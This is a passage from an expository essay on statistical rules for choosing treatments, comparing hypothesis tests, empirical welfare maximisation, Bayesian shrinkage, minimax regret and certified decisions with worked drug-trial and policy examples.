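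The smoothness assumption matters here as it did in Dane County, but it is now part of a prior instead of a fixed bound. In simulations where the existing rule never varied, priors that assumed smoother effects led to more harm to groups, because the model extrapolated further. In simulations with a randomised treatment, a limit of around 5% could even raise the average outcome when data were scarce or noisy, because it blocked changes based on chance.

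The estimated benefits for Vietnam come from the same model that chose the new tables, so they are not an independent check. The model also assumes that one region's score did not affect outcomes in another, which is doubtful if fighters or refugees moved between them. Separate evidence comes from the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, who in 2018 compared regions just above and just below the points where the score changed. Those just above were less likely to be bombed, and the comparison indicated that air strikes had increased insurgent activity and reduced civic engagement. This supports raising the scores of regions near those points, but is much weaker evidence about regions far from them.

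## A new drug against the standard one: what the guarantee costs

Ben-Michael and colleagues kept most of Dane County's scoring system because they could not rule out, from the records, that changing it would do harm. Any procedure that requires this assurance will also reject some changes that would have helped. This drawback is easiest to see when a clinic is comparing one new drug with its standard one. Suppose a randomised trial gives an unbiased, normally distributed estimate of the average improvement. In this case, neither hidden confounding nor a search through many candidates affects the estimate.

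We measure effects in standard errors of the estimate. In a trial with a standard error of 5 percentage points, an effect of 1 means the drug raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points. If the true effect is $\tau$, the estimate $X$ has a normal distribution with mean $\tau$ and standard deviation 1. Suppose every new drug has a true effect of either +1 or −1.

### Three rules for one estimate

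With only two options, EWM adopts the new drug if $X>0$. A one-sided 5% test adopts it if $X>1.645$. The chance that $X$ exceeds a cutoff $c$ is $\Phi(\tau-c)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. EWM therefore adopts a good drug with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, and a harmful one with probability $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%. For the test, these probabilities are $\Phi(-0.645)$, or 26%, and $\Phi(-2.645)$, or 0.4%.

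A Bayesian rule also uses a prior, which here is a belief about the share $p$ of new drugs that are good. An estimate of $X$ is $e^{2X}$ times as likely from a good drug as from a harmful one, so after the trial

$$\text{odds that the drug is good}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{2X}.$$

The rule adopts the drug if its posterior mean, the expected effect given the data, is positive. Because the two possible effects are equal and opposite, this happens when the odds that the drug is good exceed 1, that is, when $X>\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. If half of new drugs are good, the cutoff is zero and the rule is the same as EWM. If 10% are good, the cutoff is $\tfrac12\ln 9$, or 1.10, and the rule adopts 46% of good drugs and 1.8% of harmful ones.

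A rule's average gain per candidate is $p$ times its chance of adopting a good drug, minus $1-p$ times its chance of adopting a harmful one. When half of the drugs are good, EWM's average gain is 0.5 × 0.841 − 0.5 × 0.159 = 0.34.

| Rule | Half of drugs good | 10% good | 1% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt if the estimate is positive | 0.34 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Adopt if it exceeds 1.645 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.001 |
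| Adopt if the posterior mean is positive | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

When half of the drugs are good, the test loses more than 60% of the possible gain. When only 10% are good, EWM does more harm than good and the test comes close to the best result. The Bayesian rule never does worse than the others, but only because the table's figures assume that it uses the correct share of good drugs. If the clinic assumed that 10% of the drugs were good when half were, its gain would be 0.22 instead of 0.34. If it assumed that half were good when only 10% were, it would lose 0.06, as EWM does.

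### Harmful drugs and inflated estimates among those that pass

The error level does not limit the share of adopted drugs that are harmful. A good drug is about 64 times as likely to pass the test as a harmful one, but if 10% of candidates are good and the rest are harmful, there are nine times as many harmful ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 259 good drugs and 37 harmful ones would then pass, so 12% of adopted drugs would be harmful. If only 1% of candidates were good, 61% of adopted drugs would be harmful, although each harmful drug would still have a 0.4% chance of passing.

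A low share of harmful adoptions isn't necessarily the best aim either. In the 10% case, 26% of the drugs the Bayesian rule adopts are harmful, twice the share for the test. Its average gain is still higher because it also adopts many more good drugs.

Passing the test also does not make the estimate accurate. A drug with a true effect of 1 passes only if its estimate is above 1.645, so every estimate that passes is too high by at least 65%. The average is

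$$\mathbb E[X\mid X>1.645]=1+\frac{\varphi(0.645)}{1-\Phi(0.645)}=1+\frac{0.324}{0.259}\approx 2.25,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Under EWM's lower cutoff, the average estimate of an adopted drug with the same true effect is 1.29. A stricter test therefore makes the reported results more inflated when the effect is small compared with the noise. For a drug with a true effect of 3, which passes 91% of the time, the average passing estimate is only 3.17.

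Reporting the lower confidence bound, $X-1.645$, is safer but only partly solves the problem. For a drug with a true effect of 1, the bound exceeds the true effect in 5% of all trials. The drug passes in all of those trials, so if the clinic reports the bound only when the drug passes, about 19% of the reported bounds are too high. A second trial of the adopted drug would give an unbiased estimate.

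### Manski's case against tests

Since 2004, Charles Manski has argued that hypothesis tests are the wrong tool for choosing treatments. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, restates three objections that he and Aleksey Tetenov made in 2016. First, researchers conventionally allow a 5% chance of adopting a useless treatment but a 10–20% chance of missing a good one, and the theory of testing gives no reason for the difference. Second, tests don't account for the size of the loss, although a mistake that causes many deaths should be less acceptable than one that causes few. Third, the standard theory compares only two treatments, while doctors often choose among several.

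Manski judges a rule by its regret, which for two treatments is the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by how much worse it is. Since nobody knows the true effect, he uses the minimax-regret criterion, which prefers the rule whose largest regret under any possible effect is smallest. In many common settings, this criterion leads to the empirical success rule, which picks the treatment with the best average outcome in the trial, or to something close to it. When one new drug is compared with the standard one, the empirical success rule is the same as EWM.

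The empirical success rule, which uses a cutoff of zero, has a maximum regret of 0.17 standard errors, which occurs when the true effect is about 0.75 standard errors in either direction. The 5% test has a maximum regret of 0.84 standard errors, which occurs at an effect of 1.46 standard errors, where the test misses a good drug 57% of the time. In a trial with 200 patients on each drug and a recovery rate of around 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so maximum regret is 0.85 points for the rule and 4.2 points for the test. The trial would have to include about 24 times as many patients for the test's maximum regret to be as low as the rule's.

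Manski illustrates the practical consequences with an early COVID-19 treatment trial. In 2020, Cao and colleagues gave 99 patients in China the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir plus standard care, and 100 standard care alone. Within 28 days, 19.2% of the first group and 25.0% of the second had died. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a death rate 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to one 5.7 points higher, and the researchers concluded that "no benefit was observed". Manski objects that the trial gave suggestive evidence of a benefit, and that failing to reject a hypothesis does not make it true. He accepts that it can be reasonable to defer to standard care when that care is known to work well, but no such treatment existed for COVID-19 in early 2020.

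The estimate favoured the drugs by almost exactly one standard error, so someone following the empirical success rule would have adopted them if deaths were all that mattered. The much larger RECOVERY trial in Britain later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. One case cannot show which rule is better over many drugs, but such disappointments will be common if most candidate drugs don't work.

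The choice of criterion also affects how large a trial should be. The MSLT-II trial compared removing lymph nodes with observation in 1,939 melanoma patients. Its investigators considered a 5-point difference in survival meaningful and accepted a 17% chance of missing it. Manski and Tetenov multiply these numbers to get an acceptable regret of 0.85 points, and calculate that 488 patients would be enough to keep regret that low. They count lymphedema, a swelling that the surgery can cause, as reducing a patient's welfare by a fifth. However, the investigators accepted that regret only for missing a benefit. Testing at the 5% level keeps the regret from adopting a harmful treatment much lower, and this extra protection would be lost with the smaller trial.

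Minimax regret can also lead to strange choices. *Producing Policy Recommendations* describes Manski's 2004 formula for when to choose treatments separately for different groups. For the clinic's two equally large age groups, the formula favours separate choices even with a single patient per group on each drug, because the worst case for a shared choice is a drug that helps everyone in one group and harms everyone in the other. The same review describes a result by Jörg Stoye for characteristics measured so finely that no two people share them. If nothing limits how much outcomes can differ between similar people, following minimax regret means ignoring the data and treating each person with probability 1/2. Limiting those differences, as the Dane County analysis did, avoids this.

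Average regret also hides how much the outcome varies from one trial to the next. When a drug has an effect of −1, the empirical success rule has an average regret of 0.16, but its actual regret is 1 in 16% of trials and zero in the rest. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) penalises large regrets more heavily by squaring them. The best rule then treats only a fraction of patients, which the review gives as

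$$\frac{e^{2.46X}}{1+e^{2.46X}}.$$

The clinic would give the new drug to 92% of patients if the estimate were 1, and to half of them if it were zero. This hedges against a bad trial, but according to the review, few policymakers are likely to assign a treatment to a whole population at random.

### How much worse a false adoption would have to be

One could defend the 5% test by arguing that adopting a harmful drug is worse than missing a good one. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, works out how much worse it would have to be. For a cutoff $T$, the largest regret from a false adoption and the largest regret from a missed improvement are

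$$R_{\text{false}}(T)=\max_{h>0}\,h\,\Phi(-h-T),\qquad R_{\text{missed}}(T)=\max_{h>0}\,h\,\Phi(T-h),$$

where $h$ is the size of the harm or benefit in standard errors. A decision maker who gives false adoptions $K$ times as much weight chooses the cutoff at which $K\,R_{\text{false}}=R_{\text{missed}}$. With equal weights, the cutoff is zero.

At $T=1.645$, the cutoff for a 5% test, the largest regret from a false adoption is 0.0082. It occurs when the drug's effect is −0.42, and such a drug passes 1.9% of the time. The largest regret from a missed improvement is 0.84, about 102 times as large, so the 5% test is the right choice for someone who thinks a false adoption is 102 times as bad as a missed improvement of the same size. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a 1% test corresponds to a weight of about 970 on false adoptions. A weight of 10 gives a cutoff of about 0.85,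 roughly a 20% test.

The weight of 102 comes from comparing two worst cases. Few people would defend a weight that large, but a decision maker who knows something about the candidate drugs can justify the test with a much smaller one. When effects are +1 or −1 and half of the drugs are good, the cutoff of 1.645 maximises the weighted average gain if harm counts $e^{3.29}$, or about 27, times as much as benefit. When only 10% are good, a weight of 3 is enough.

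### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to adjust every estimate before choosing the highest. In the simplest version, the true improvements of the candidates follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. A candidate with estimate $X$ and standard error $s$ then has the posterior mean

$$m+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+s^2}\,(X-m).$$

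The formula moves each estimate towards $m$, and moves noisier ones further. If the prior is right, the posterior mean is the average true improvement of all candidates that would produce the same data. Because the choice depends only on the data, selecting the candidate with the highest posterior mean does not make that mean too high on average. The same is true of drugs that pass a test. If 10% of drugs are good, an estimate of 2.25 gives a posterior mean of 0.82.

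The prior can also change which candidate ranks first. Suppose the prior mean is zero. Rule A from the clinic example has an estimated improvement of 6 points with a standard error of 4, and rule B has an estimated improvement of 4 points with a standard error of 1.

| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean of A | Posterior mean of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.2 | 3.2 | B |
| 10 points | 5.2 | 4.0 | A |

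The choice switches at a prior standard deviation of about 5.4 points. With only two candidates, the data provide little evidence about which value is right.

Shrinkage alone doesn't prevent the clinic from replacing its current rule with a useless one. The best-looking of the clinic's twenty useless rules had an estimated improvement of 3.7 points on average. With a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, this shrinks to about 0.7 points, which is more realistic but still positive, so the clinic would switch. With a prior mean of −1 point, the posterior mean would be slightly below zero and the clinic would keep its current rule.

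When there are many similar candidates, an analyst can estimate the prior from their results, a method called empirical Bayes. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, warn that the method can be sensitive to the assumed form of the prior when there are few comparable studies. The least precise estimates then depend mostly on the fitted prior, so an error in the prior affects them most.

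### When a guarantee makes sense

Distrust of priors is one of the better reasons to want a guarantee. A company and a regulator that start with different priors could reach opposite decisions from the same trial, whereas a test's error rate does not depend on anyone's opinion of new drugs. Manski rejects tests but shares some of this distrust. He accepts Bayesian methods when the prior has a credible basis, and quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that an analysis can be "terrible in a practical sense if an inappropriate prior distribution is used".

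A fixed error level also makes officials easier to hold to account. A legislature can set the level before a trial begins and check afterwards whether the agency followed it. If the agency could choose its prior after seeing the data, it could justify almost any decision. Setting the prior in advance would solve much of this problem, but people would have to agree on more than a single number.

Switching costs are a weaker argument for a stricter standard. If changing drugs is expensive, the clinic can subtract the cost from the benefit, as Kitagawa and Tetenov did for job training. Suppose again that half of the drugs are good. A cost equal to half of a good drug's benefit raises the best cutoff from zero to 0.55. To raise it to 1.645, the cost would have to equal 93% of that benefit. A stricter standard makes more sense if the clinic could not reverse the change or would not notice that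 the new drug was doing harm.

People who propose a change may also gain from it even if it doesn't work. Tetenov's *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information* (2012) uses this to explain why regulators might use one-sided tests. In the model, a company profits from approval even if its drug is harmful, knows more than the regulator about the drug's quality, and must pay for the trial in advance.

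Suppose approval is worth $400 million to the company and a trial costs $30 million. Under a 5% test, a useless or harmful drug earns at most $20 million on average (0.05 × 400). That is less than the trial costs, so a company that knows this about its drug will not run one. A drug with an effect of +1 earns about $104 million on average, so it is worth testing. If the regulator approved every drug with a positive estimate, even a drug with an effect of −1 would earn $63 million on average, and companies would submit more such drugs. The 5% test therefore changes the mix of candidates, which the earlier comparison held fixed.

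This argument supports a guarantee, but not specifically at the 5% level. To deter bad drugs, the error level must be no higher than the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. That ratio is 7.5% here, but it would be 3% if approval were worth $1 billion. The argument is also weaker for a hospital that learns a rule from its own records, because the hospital doesn't profit from adopting a bad rule.

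Epanomeritakis and Viviano suggest adopting a policy if its estimate is high enough, rejecting it if the estimate is low enough and collecting more data if the estimate falls in between. The cutoffs depend on the cost and precision of the next study. If another study would be too expensive, their rule is to adopt the policy whenever the estimate is positive. They also calculate an "A-value", the highest cost at which another study is worthwhile under minimax regret.

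They applied this to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up study as precise as the first. The median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean $310,000, so more research was worth a lot for a few programmes and very little for most. If another study cost $500,000, it would be worth running for only three programmes. The calculation leaves out the benefits people miss while waiting for the study, which could be large for a treatment in an epidemic.

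### Certified decisions

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, connect confidence sets with decisions. An analyst gives the decision maker a recommended action $\hat a$ and a number $\hat R$, called a certificate, such that

$$\Pr\bigl(L(\hat a,\theta)\le\hat R\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

for every possible state of the world $\theta$, where $L$ is the loss. For example, the analyst might recommend the new drug and certify with 95% confidence that at most 33% of patients will fail to recover. Chernozhukov and colleagues' budget allocation is a certified decision too, because it comes with its own lower bound on welfare.

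One way to produce a certified decision is to construct a 95% confidence set, find the worst loss each action could have within it, and recommend the action whose worst loss is smallest, with that loss as the certificate. Andrews and Chen's main theorem shows that for any certified decision, some confidence set used this way gives a certificate at least as good whatever the data turn out to be, apart from a technical allowance when no action attains the minimum.

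The proof starts from an existing recommendation and its certificate. The states in which the recommended action's loss is no greater than the certificate form a 95% confidence set, because they include the true state at least 95% of the time. By construction, the recommended action's worst loss within this set is no greater than the certificate. The action with the smallest worst loss within the set must do at least as well.

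For people who want a certificate, the theorem gives a way to look for the best one. It does not show which confidence set to use or that anyone should want a certificate.

For a single new drug, the decision depends on how the clinic measures loss. If the loss is harm relative to the standard drug, the one-sided test gives the best certified decision. When the estimate is 1, the clinic keeps the standard drug, with a certified improvement of zero. If the loss is regret, using the usual two-sided 95% interval leads the clinic to adopt the new drug whenever the estimate is positive. For the same estimate of 1, the interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96. Regret could be as high as 0.96 with the new drug and 2.96 with the standard one, so the clinic adopts the new drug. Both decisions have a 95% guarantee. Much of the disagreement between Manski and the defenders of tests is therefore about whether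 to measure losses relative to the current treatment or the best one.

Andrews and Chen also consider who benefits from certificates. They imagine a decision maker who delegates the analysis, knows the loss $C$ from a safe default, and trusts the certificate but little else about the data. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and this person accepts the recommendation only when the certificate is no higher than $C$, the expected loss is at most

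$$C+\delta(1-C).$$

A clinic may know that 35% of patients fail to recover on the standard drug. If it follows certificates with a 5% error level, its expected failure rate will be at most 38.25%, even if every drug it wrongly adopts fails for everyone.

Someone who cared only about the worst case would always choose the safe default to avoid even that risk. Someone who fully trusts a prior doesn't need certificates. They are more useful to a person who expects recommendations to be good on average but wants to limit the damage if they aren't. Andrews and Chen show that such a person should either never accept a recommendation or accept every one whose certificate is at most $C$. In the second case, the person may also accept some recommendations with slightly worse certificates, with a probability that falls as the certificate gets worse.

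These results hold even for a useless certificate, such as one that nearly always reports the largest possible loss. The guarantee limits the harm from following bad advice but does not ensure that the advice is informative.

A certificate also depends on how people will respond to the decision. Creating Moves to Opportunity, an experiment in Seattle, helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods where children from such families were estimated to do best as adults. Andrews and Chen certify a gain of at least 4.0 percentile ranks in the children's adult income if families spread evenly over the recommended areas. If families might cluster in the worst of these areas, they can certify a gain only if the families spread over at least 45% of them. The families actually moved to about 35% of the areas, and at that level the certificate is slightly negative. This doesn't show that the programme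 failed, because the calculation assumes that families chose the worst areas on the list.
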